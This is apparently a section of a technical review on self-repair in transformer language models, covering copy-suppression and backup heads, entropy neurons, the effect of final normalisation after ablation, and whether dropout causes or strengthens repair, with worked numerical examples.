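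L10H7's correction lowers the loss on average, but it makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues found a similar problem when a model's knowledge conflicts with a false statement in the text. The heads that help the model give the true answer work by suppressing copying in general, and strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

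### The share of self-repair that suppression explains

When the name movers stop predicting the right name, L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured the resulting repair by ablating the three name movers on the IOI task and recording how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total change. This is close to the third that Gupta and colleagues attributed to weaker copy suppression in GPT-2 XL.

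The negative heads respond to the name movers in particular. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads, using sentences with other names. The negative heads then stopped attending more to the right name than to the repeated one.

Backup heads account for much of the remaining repair, and suppression doesn't explain them. Negative heads and backup heads both react to what the name movers write, but in opposite ways:

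| Type of head | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to it more | lowers its logit | suppresses it less |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit | copies it more |

The backup heads don't seem to respond to the prediction itself. Part of the name movers' output directly raises the right name's logit, and the rest, which is at right angles to that part, has no direct effect on the logit. When McDougall and colleagues removed the first part from the input that determines where the backup heads attend, most of those heads hardly changed. The backup heads must be responding to something else the name movers write, which the researchers couldn't identify. The negative heads respond to both parts.

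This counts against the simplest calibration account of backup heads, in which they copy a name less because the model already predicts it strongly enough. It doesn't rule out calibration pressure as the reason they formed. The gradient pᵢ − yᵢ depends only on the final probability, so training could reach the right probability with one head that copies too strongly and another that suppresses the excess, or with several heads that copy less when another has already copied.

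Suppressors can also compensate for one another. Suppose two in a row each cancel 55% of the prediction that reaches them. The first reduces log-odds of 2.0 to 0.90, and the second reduces these to 0.405. If researchers ablate the first, the second receives the full 2.0 and cancels 1.10 instead of 0.495. The output rises by only 0.495, from 0.405 to 0.90, although the first suppressor had been removing 1.10. The second actively compensates for more than half of the loss by cancelling more of the prediction.

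McDougall and colleagues describe how, once L10H7 has suppressed a token, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. The same mechanism can therefore produce released erasure, where ablating a copying head leaves suppressors with less to erase, and active compensation, where ablating one suppressor makes another do more.

### Theories about why suppressing heads form

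McDougall and colleagues write that they don't know why language models form these heads. They offer three theories:

- Suppressing heads may reduce overconfidence, because pushing an already confident prediction higher gains little if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong.
- They may correct naive copying. Many words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily.
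- They may correct a side effect of *tied embeddings*. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, so each token's own vector tends to predict that token again.

The third theory can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have no tied embeddings and were trained without dropout. The other two are hard to tell apart. All three theories can explain why L10H7 suppresses common function words such as "of" and "the" least. The measurements of overconfidence support the first theory, but the researchers note that better calibration could be a side effect of heads that formed for another reason. A head may also gain new uses after it forms, so its main benefit in the finished model may not be why it formed.

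In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing are unsure why a model would use whole heads for suppression. They also found no head in larger models that matched the description as cleanly as L10H7. The best-understood example of the calibration account is in a small model from 2019, and nobody has established how much of the repair in larger models works the same way.

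### Why training does not simply shrink the copying head

In the worked example, a copying head that added only 0.405 would give the same prediction without any suppressor. It would also need smaller weights, so weight decay should favour it. The example therefore does not explain why training would keep both components.

Gradient descent adjusts the copying head and the suppressor at the same time, which partly explains why training doesn't correct overconfidence by shrinking the copying head alone. If the copying head writes a and the suppressor cancels a fraction k of it, the output is a(1−k). When a and k are single weights trained in small steps, each step changes a in proportion to 1−k and k in proportion to a. Starting from a = 2 and k = 0, training that reduces the output to about 0.4 ends with a = 1.75 and k = 0.77. Most of the reduction comes from the suppressor, because a small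 change in k has a larger effect when a is large. If a starts at 1 instead, training reaches the same output by shrinking a to 0.64, and the suppressor cancels only 36% of that. The exact split depends on how the weights produce a and k.

This explains how a suppressor could form, but weight decay could still gradually remove it. The suppressor has a more lasting use because no single boost from the copying head suits every context. Suppose copying is right 90% of the time in half of all contexts and 30% of the time in the other half, and the copying head can't tell them apart. Alone, it does best by adding 0.405 everywhere, which gives an expected loss of 0.673. A later component can also use what intervening layers have written, so it may be able to distinguish the two kinds of context. If it can, the copying head can add 2.20 everywhere, which is right for the first kind, and the suppressor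 can subtract 3.04 in the second. The expected loss then falls to 0.468, which shrinking the copying head alone could not achieve.

This version also predicts that self-repair varies between contexts. In the first kind of context, the suppressor is inactive, so ablating the copying head produces no repair. In the second kind, the ablation raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 0, and self-repair is 3.04, which is more than the head's entire direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found similar variation from token to token, but they didn't check whether suppression caused it.

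A small copying head followed by a component that boosts it in the right contexts would work equally well. The solution training finds may depend on which parts form first. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that copying heads form before suppression in Pythia models on the IOI task. The early copying pushed the models towards the wrong name, yet their loss on ordinary text kept falling. Copying may therefore have helped overall while hurting on sentences of this kind, which would favor adding a correction and keeping the copying heads.

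In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and two attention heads to sort lists of numbers. The heads' roles depended on how much the gaps between neighbouring numbers varied in the training lists. When the gaps varied very little, the task was simple enough for one head to do the sorting alone, and weight decay shrank the other almost to nothing. When the gaps varied more, the second head became a copy suppressor. When they varied more still, each head copied a different range of numbers.

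Where the suppressor survived, its benefit was small. Ablating it slightly raised the loss but left the model's accuracy unchanged. Ablation also made the model's predictions less confident, so this suppressor had been increasing confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppressing heads calibrate copying, reducing confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and increasing it where copying is nearly always right.

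The sorting model's suppressor couldn't produce self-repair, because it is in the same layer as the copying head and can't respond to it.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A model can also become less confident without lowering any particular token's logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies two kinds of neuron in the last MLP layer that affect how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens.

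*Entropy neurons* have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are like this. Writing in these directions lengthens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink towards their average.

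For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron writes a vector three quarters as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes 25% longer. The logits shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 80%, 16% and 3%, so the top token becomes less likely but the ranking stays the same.

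Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, freezing the scale did not significantly change the ablation's effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

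*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the same mechanism with GPT-2 models retrained to work without normalisation. These models still had entropy neurons, but ablating them had almost no effect, whereas it substantially changed the original models' predictions.

*Token-frequency neurons* directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies, so moving towards them is another way to hedge. One such neuron in Pythia-410M does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

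The evidence for a calibration role is strongest for one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small. On ordinary text, it slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. It was especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, so that copying predicted the second half almost perfectly. Holding the neuron's activation at its first-half average reduced the entropy of the second-half predictions by up to 70%. On natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

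Copying heads drive this neuron. Its average activation in the repeated half fell from about 9 to about 4 when the researchers disabled one induction head, but only to about 8 when they replaced that head's output with its average over repeated text. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating, whichever token comes next. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this connection by studying whether entropy neurons regulate how much a model copies from its context.

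The token-frequency neuron in Pythia-410M doesn't always act as a hedge, since ablating it on repeated text made the predictions less confident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions, and the two differed in confidence. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons couldn't explain the difference. The comparison was based on weights, however, so the same neurons could still be more active in one version than in the other.

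Stolfo and colleagues also found that dropout may encourage entropy neurons. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. In the version trained with dropout, the output matrix mapped some directions closer to zero, which would help entropy neurons work. But entropy neurons also occur in models trained without dropout.

### Whether these neurons contribute to self-repair

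Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest how entropy neurons could produce self-repair, though the team didn't measure it. Suppose the correct token's logit is 5.0 above the average, a copying head contributes 1.0 of this, and an entropy neuron that responds to copying has made the residual stream 25% longer. Without the neuron, the logit would be 6.25 and the head's share 1.25. If researchers ablate the head and the neuron turns off, the logit stays at 5.0 (6.25 − 1.25), so self-repair is 1.0. If the neuron stays active, the logit drops to 4.0 and self-repair is zero. This example ignores the head's own effect on the length of the stream.

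Evidence supports two parts of this chain. Disabling an induction head makes an entropy neuron less active, and the final normalisation contributes to measured repair. But normalisation can produce repair without any neuron responding, as it does for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda's method for dividing repair among components would count its contribution as part of the normalisation. To separate the two, researchers could ablate a head while holding the entropy neurons at their normal activations and check how much of the repair disappears.

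Token-frequency neurons are less likely to produce consistent repair. If an ablation changed their activity, the correct token's logit would rise or fall depending on whether that token is common or rare.

Rushing and Nanda connected self-repair with last-layer erasing neurons, which lower a token's logit directly. They ablated one late head in Llama 7B and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, which suggests that different neurons suppress different predictions. Calibration pressure could explain why erasing neurons form, but Rushing and Nanda didn't test whether these neurons make the model's probabilities more accurate.

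## Self-repair as a side effect of imprecise balance and of the ablation itself

Self-repair may be a side effect of training and ablation, rather than the work of components that exist to cope with damage. Training adjusts a model until its final logits are right, which may leave some contributions too large and others that offset them for no further purpose. Ablating one of the large contributions would then produce what looks like repair. The ablation can also create apparent repair by changing the norm of the residual stream, or by putting the model into a state that no ordinary text produces.

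### Training constrains the sum of contributions

The loss depends only on the final logits, so an early component that adds 1.5 to a logit and later components that together subtract 0.5 give the same loss as a single component that adds 1. The gradient pᵢ − yᵢ is the same for every contribution to the logit, so it doesn't determine how large each one should be.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that answers a question with the help of a document. If the question contributes u to the right answer's logit and the document contributes v, the loss is ln(1 + e^−(u+v)), which depends only on the sum of u and v. But if training pairs each document with one that supports the opposite answer, v changes sign while u stays the same, and the loss is lowest when u is zero. Training therefore leaves the split between u and v undetermined only to the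 extent that the two contributions always occur together.

That proof comes from work on training one model to imitate another, not from work on self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues come closest to stating the deflationary view in print. They conclude that ablation only releases an opposition already present in the intact model, but they don't trace that opposition to the way training divides up a sum. The combined claim, the *imprecise-balance hypothesis*, is therefore an inference from both works. It holds that some components overshoot, later ones subtract the excess, and ablating an overshooting component also removes part of the subtraction.

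### How overshoot alone produces apparent repair

The two-layer model from the discussion of dropout shows how large this effect could be. Layer 1 writes a, layer 2 writes c + da, and the correct output is 1. Leave out dropout, hold layer 1 at a, and let gradient descent with small steps adjust c and d from zero. If r = 1 − a − c − da is the remaining error, c changes at the rate r and d at the rate a·r, so d always equals a times c. Training stops when r reaches zero, at

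c = (1 − a)/(1 + a²), d = a(1 − a)/(1 + a²)

Self-repair is −ad, as before:

| a | c | d | Output without layer 1 | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

When a is 1.5, the output is too high by 0.5. Gradient descent corrects this by training layer 2 to subtract a constant 0.15 and another 0.35 through a term that depends on layer 1. Ablating layer 1 removes that term, and the formula counts the 0.35 as self-repair. But layer 2 never supports the right answer. Without layer 1, the output is −0.15, which is further from the target than if layer 2 wrote nothing.

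When a is 0.5, layer 2 learns to build on layer 1, so ablating layer 1 has a total effect of 0.6, more than its direct effect of 0.5. This extra damage from undershoot is smaller than the repair from overshoot. If a were 1.5 for half of all early components and 0.5 for the other half, average self-repair would still be positive, at about 0.12. Rushing and Nanda focused on the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Heads probably overshoot most on those tokens, so this focus could raise the average further.

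Training layer 1 too weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Layer 1 starts at 1.5 and ends at about 1.38, and self-repair is 0.26. Weight decay is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. The zero-error solution with the smallest sum of squares has a = 0.49, c = 0.41 and d = 0.20, and its self-repair is about −0.1. Long training with weight decay should therefore slowly remove an overshoot that has no use. The overshoot can last only if training stops before then or if the overshoot is useful, as it would be if later components calibrate an overconfident copying head.

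### Opposing contributions in intact models

In real models, many of the contributions to a logit cancel out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divided the logit of the predicted token among MLP neurons and the individual numbers that attention heads produce. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token typically added up to seven times the net contribution. If the net contribution is 1, there is about 8 in favour and 7 against, so weakening the opposing contributions by 5% would add 0.35 to the logit. In a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small, removing the components that contributed most lowered the logit by only 42–50% of the sum of their contributions.

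However, most of this cancelling may not correct overshoot. Oskin also looked at pairs of texts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. The components that lowered the losing token's logit lowered other tokens' logits about as much. Oskin interprets the opposing contributions as mostly upkeep of the residual stream, which has to carry many kinds of information at once.

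Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later units respond to a particular early signal. Of the 68 units with a reliable slope, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The two-layer model produces both kinds, from overshoot and undershoot. The proportion means little, though, because the researchers tested only units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that during ordinary processing in five of seven model families, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing that output sometimes made the next layer write in the missing output's direction instead.

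This opposition looks too orderly to be leftover imbalance. It grew stronger during training despite weight decay, which should have removed cancellation that served no purpose. It was also selective, with the next layer cancelling some directions in the earlier layer's output almost exactly and amplifying others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this. The pattern also can't explain every case of self-repair, since they didn't find it in GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads.

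### How normalisation enlarges what remains

On the deflationary view, some self-repair is also a side effect of the ablation itself. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Components that support the same prediction tend to point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10, and a head contributes a vector of length 1 in exactly the same direction. Without the head, the length is 9, and normalisation makes everything that remains 11% larger than before. If the head's output had been at right angles to the rest of the stream, the increase would be only 0.5%.

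Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for a head that only the final normalisation follows. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Subtracting the change in direct effect gives

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit + change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12 above the average and the head contributes 0.5 to that difference, so removing the head directly leaves 11.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, self-repair is 0.02 × 11.5 = 0.23, nearly half of what the head contributed. If S/S′ is 1.05, self-repair is 0.575, which is more than the head contributed, so removing the head raises the logit. Such a small change in length matters because it rescales all of the remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

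This kind of repair restores no information. Normalisation also enlarges the logits of wrong tokens, so if a wrong token has the highest logit after the ablation, normalisation raises that token's probability.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most. Resample ablation reduced the normalisation factor on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Zero ablation only removes the head's vector, whereas the other methods substitute a new one that can restore some of the length. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. But the difference between methods varies by head, and for one head in GPT-2 small all three changed the factor by similar amounts.

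### How much repair normalisation explains

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They warn that this figure shows the mechanism matters but isn't a precise measurement. To get it, they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because otherwise a few extreme values dominated the average. An average of 30% could also mean that normalisation restored the whole effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

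The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda later describe it as a share of self-repair. If everything after the head restored a total of 60% of its direct effect, normalisation's 30% would be half of the self-repair.

Other measurements suggest that most repair comes from something other than normalisation. Gupta and colleagues attributed about a seventh of the repair in GPT-2 XL to normalisation. McGrath and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed when they measured each layer's contribution, so rescaling can't explain the roughly 70% of the lost logit that later layers restored. When Gong and colleagues froze normalisation in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

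Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units they examined most closely. These units' contributions to the right answer went from negative to positive. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, which can't change its sign, so the units' outputs must have changed.

Freezing the normalisation factor controls for rescaling more reliably than measuring damage by the gap between the predicted token's logit and the next-highest logit. Oskin recommends using this gap because anything added equally to all logits cancels out, but rescaling multiplies the logits, so it enlarges the gap too.

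### States that ordinary text never produces

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were "intentionally self-repairing". After finding the effect of normalisation, they came to think that many cases may be uninteresting results of pushing a model into unfamiliar states. An ablation can produce a combination of internal values that no input would produce, so training has never adjusted the model's response to it. They don't claim that this accounts for all self-repair.

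Unfamiliar states could explain why models respond erratically to ablation, but not why the response tends to compensate, since it could just as easily add to the damage. They also don't easily explain responses to gentler interventions. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their straight lines within the range that an early signal covers on ordinary statements. The lines then predicted responses to intermediate strengths not used for fitting, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Later units therefore respond to changes of a normal size, although the researchers changed one signal at a time and real text would change many together.

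The choice of ablation can still distort how much repair an experiment finds. In the true-or-false task, resample ablation replaces an early neuron's activation with its value on another statement. When the original statement is true, the signal hardly changes if the other statement is also true, but reverses if it is false. Suppose the signal is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a later unit's contribution rises by half of any drop in the signal. That contribution then rises by either 0 or 1, depending on which statement the researchers drew. Using the mean activation instead is not always safer. Mean ablation was neutral across a balanced set of statements, but for single pairs it could push the signal to about five times its normal strength.

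### Overcorrection and noise as evidence

If the balance is loose, repair should vary from token to token. A later component may learn a correction that is right on average but wrong in particular cases. Suppose it subtracts 0.8 from the logit whenever a copying head is active, while the head adds 1.5 on some tokens and 0.5 on others. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.7 on the first set of tokens but rises by 0.3 on the others. The rise is overcorrection, meaning that the prediction improves after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda observed this on some tokens.

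The two-layer calculation can't produce overcorrection because d never falls below −1, so layer 2 never subtracts more than layer 1 wrote. Overcorrection requires either a correction that fits one token poorly, as in this example, or a contribution from normalisation, which overcorrects when S/S′ is large enough.

Rushing and Nanda's study of single neurons is consistent with self-repair arising from many small imbalances. They ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how neurons in the last MLP layer responded. About 60% hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. In three of the four models, most of the neurons that contributed the most repair had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, as the hypothesis predicts.

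But noise is weak evidence for loose balance because other explanations predict it too. A real backup could respond too strongly on one token and not at all on another, particularly if the model rarely or never used it during training. Resample ablation also adds variation through the choice of replacement text. Backup heads are harder to explain by loose balance, because several of them copy the right name once the name movers are ablated, which is more than just ceasing to subtract from the output.

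The hypothesis also predicts that components should appear to be repaired on tokens where they overshoot, and that removing them should do extra damage on tokens where they undershoot. Researchers could test this by using the tuned lens to check whether a head pushes the draft prediction above or below its final value, then comparing the effects of ablating it in the two cases. Rushing and Nanda concentrated on repair, but their data include cases of such extra damage.

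## Do models trained without dropout still repair themselves?

Models trained without dropout do repair themselves, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair. It could still make repair stronger.

McGrath and colleagues wrote that they had disproved Wang and colleagues' dropout hypothesis, because they found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. How much this disproves depends on the version of the hypothesis, and on whether models trained without dropout show the same kind of self-repair as models trained with it.

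### Self-repair and dropout across models

The table lists the main models in which researchers have measured self-repair. The dropout settings for GPT-2 and Llama come from *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), and the setting for Pythia comes from McDougall and colleagues. (The Liu cited here is Houjun Liu, not the co-author of the work on depth and loss.) For the newer models, "probably none" is an inference from the *Drop Dropout* paper's general remark that large language models no longer use dropout.

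| Models | Dropout in pretraining | Who measured self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Medium and XL | 0.1 | Wang and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda; Gupta and colleagues |
| Chinchilla-type model, 7B | none | McGrath and colleagues |
| Pythia, 160M to 12B | none | Rushing and Nanda; Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama 7B | none reported | Rushing and Nanda |
| Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | probably none | Ahmad and colleagues |
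| Llama 3.1 8B | probably none | Gupta and colleagues |

Self-repair occurs in every row of the table, but the studies measured different things. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on factual prompts, Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, and Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from one or two neurons in a true-or-false task. For example, the 70% restored in the Chinchilla-type model can't be meaningfully compared with the 11% loss of margin in GPT-2 small.

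Comparisons within one study are more useful than comparisons across studies. Rushing and Nanda used the same procedure on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and found repaired heads in the later layers of all three. The last-layer neurons that contributed most to repair were mostly erasing neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but not in Llama 7B. If dropout determined how models repair themselves, we would expect Pythia to resemble Llama, which was also trained without dropout, rather than GPT-2.

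Some of the repair in dropout-free models comes from the final normalisation, which needs no special training. To show that later components also compensate, researchers have to prevent them from responding and check whether the damage gets worse. Gupta and colleagues did this in six Pythia models on the IOI task. They first ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of support for the right name. They then repeated the ablation while holding the heads that had responded most at their normal outputs.

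Holding the responding heads fixed increased the damage in all six models, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits. These heads did not include the two classed as copy suppressors. When Gupta and colleagues held the suppressors fixed as well, the 410-million-parameter model lost 0.73 logits, nearly all of what the ablation had removed. Without this restriction, its margin had ended up slightly above normal.

The Pythia experiment is better evidence against the dropout hypothesis than the original Hydra result because it measures single heads, not whole layers, and separates the main suppressing heads from the others. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so when a later layer supports a token more strongly after an ablation, some of its heads may be copying more or others may be suppressing less. The experiment shows that training without dropout can produce heads whose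 reaction protects the prediction, though it doesn't show that those heads were idle before the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. As they weakened and then reversed the early signal in each of four models, at least one late neuron went from opposing the right answer to supporting it. They worked mainly with versions trained to follow instructions, but the base models responded in the same way. The response therefore doesn't come from instruction training, where developers sometimes use dropout even if they left it out of pretraining.

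### Copy suppression without dropout

Copy suppression produces self-repair because a head suppresses a token less when the earlier components that predicted it are ablated. Its presence in models trained without dropout therefore helps explain why they repair themselves. McDougall and colleagues looked for it by giving each head two scores. One measured how strongly the head suppressed copying of the name on the IOI task, and the other measured how strongly it lowered the logit of the token that would continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Heads that scored high on one test tended to score high on the other, which suggests that they suppress copying in general, not just copying of names.

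Suppressing heads were weaker in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But Pythia also lacks tied embeddings, and the strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were all in models that have them. The lack of dropout, the untied embeddings or the training data could explain why Pythia's heads were weaker.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the suppressing heads reduced the right name's lead in the intact model. In GPT-2 XL, which was trained with dropout, the reduction was 0.41 logits, or about 9% of the lead. In Pythia, which was trained without dropout, it ranged from about 5% in the largest model to about 25%, or 1.1 logits, in the 410-million-parameter model. Even the direction of the difference is therefore doubtful, since suppression in Pythia can be weaker or stronger than in GPT-2 XL, depending on the size of the model.

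The calibration account predicts suppressors in dropout-free models, because the overconfidence they correct arises in the intact model.

### Necessary and contributing causes

A *necessary cause* is one without which the effect never occurs. A *contributing cause* makes the effect more likely or stronger, but the effect can occur without it. People who have never smoked sometimes get lung cancer, so smoking isn't necessary for it, but smoking causes most cases.

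"Dropout causes self-repair" could therefore mean at least three things:

- Self-repair never occurs without dropout. One good counterexample refutes this, and there are now several.
- Dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which is what Wang and colleagues suggested. Results from other models can't refute this, because the same behaviour may have different causes in different models.
- Dropout makes self-repair stronger than it would otherwise be. Testing this requires models that differ only in dropout.

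The counterexamples make the second claim less plausible. Whatever produces repair in Pythia was probably also present in GPT-2, which has a similar architecture and was trained to predict text in the same way. If so, dropout isn't needed to explain why GPT-2 small has backup heads at all, though it might still explain why it has eight, or why they restore as much as they do.

The two-layer model shows how dropout could contribute without being necessary. Let layer 1 write 1 on average, with a variance of s, and suppose that layer 2's response to it, d, has a cost of κd², because layer 2 could use those weights for something else. Layer 2 can set its constant part so that the average output is right, which leaves training to minimise

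(1 + d)²s + κd²

The minimum is at d = −s/(s + κ), so self-repair is s/(s + κ). This is above zero whenever layer 1's output varies, whatever the source, and dropout increases it by adding variation.

For illustration, let ordinary differences between texts give a variance of 0.02, and let κ also be 0.02. Dropout at rate p on k equal entries, with the usual rescaling, adds p/((1−p)k) to the variance. Ignoring the effect of dropout on layer 2's own output, this gives:

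| Dropout | Added variance | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 on each of 64 entries | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 on each of 64 entries | 0.007 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 on the whole layer at once | 0.111 | 0.87 |

The values of s and κ are arbitrary, and other choices would make dropout matter more or less. But the example shows why existing comparisons provide so little evidence about the third claim. If ordinary dropout raised repair from 0.50 to 0.52, nobody could detect the increase by comparing GPT-2 with Pythia, because repair varies several-fold with model size even within the Pythia family, which was trained without dropout.

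The counterexamples also leave the natural dropout conjecture untouched, because they show only that deliberate noise is unnecessary.

### Training the same model with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues came closest to running the experiment needed to test the third claim. They trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained each model with and without dropout, using rates of 0.1 for BERT and up to 0.3 for Pythia in both the attention and MLP layers. They also tried *early dropout*, which they switched off after the first 35% of training.

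They mainly tested whether dropout still helps when a model sees its training text only once and so has little chance to overfit. It didn't help, and the models trained without it had a lower loss on new text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, but training was still slower and less stable than without dropout.

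The part of the study closest to self-repair concerns how BERT stores facts. Liu and colleagues saw reasons to expect either of two results from dropout. It might make a model give the same answer however a question is phrased, because it discourages features from relying on one another. Or it might lead the model to store copies of a fact in separate places that different phrasings draw on, making its answers less consistent.

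To find out, they used two methods to try to replace facts in the trained models with false ones of the same kind, and tested the edits on phrasings they had not used for editing. MEND trains a small extra network to turn the gradient for a new fact into changes to the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and adds a learned change to the model's internal state at a few layers and positions.

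With enough pretraining, MEND worked better on the models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked about equally well on models trained with or without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads to "multiple independent copies of facts", which makes the facts harder to change. That could also explain why the methods differ, since ReFT can override an answer without finding every place that stores it. Liu and colleagues' own explanation for the ReFT result is that the method is less sensitive to the distances between stored facts.

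The copies remain a hypothesis. Nobody located them, and MEND could have failed more often for other reasons, such as dropout producing gradients that are harder to turn into a clean edit. A more direct test would be to knock out one suspected copy at a time and check whether the model still gives the answer.

Even if the copies exist, they don't necessarily produce self-repair. Copies that all contribute all the time provide only passive redundancy. Self-repair requires active compensation, in which the remaining copies contribute more once one is removed.

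Liu and colleagues didn't measure self-repair, but they released their code and trained models, so others could measure it. No published study appears to have done so yet. The Pythia models would be the natural ones to test, because Rushing and Nanda's method already works on that family. If dropout contributes to repair, models trained with higher dropout rates should repair themselves more.

It would be fairer to compare heads with similar direct effects, because the models trained with dropout predict less well and their heads may contribute less to begin with. Researchers should also measure repair with the final normalisation held fixed. Stolfo and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia-160M models suggests that dropout encourages entropy neurons, which act through normalisation. Dropout could therefore increase repair without producing backup heads. Several training runs at each dropout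 rate would show how much repair varies by chance. Since 0.3 is three times GPT-2's rate, a clear effect at 0.3 might be much smaller in GPT-2.

### Recovering from damaged text

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) appears to show repair arising without any exposure to damage. Small transformers with either 4 or 10 attention layers and no MLP layers learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 from training data that contained no errors. Garg and Beck then replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences with zeros or other wrong numbers, leaving the last number intact. The 10-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong.

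However, both models had a dropout rate of 0.1 during training. Dropout disrupted their internal activations even though their text was clean, so they can't show what happens without dropout.

Damaged text also poses a different problem from a damaged component. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 0, 10, 12, the zero is wrong, but the other numbers still show that the step is 2. Every part of the model is working, so it only has to give more weight to the correct numbers than to the wrong one. When researchers ablate a component, the text is intact but a step of the computation is missing. The prediction then recovers only if another component can do that step or if something that opposed the missing component's output weakens.

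Ordinary training also gives a model much more practice at ignoring unhelpful evidence than at working without one of its heads, which no text requires. Even in text without errors, many words are irrelevant to the next one, so a model has to learn which words to use.

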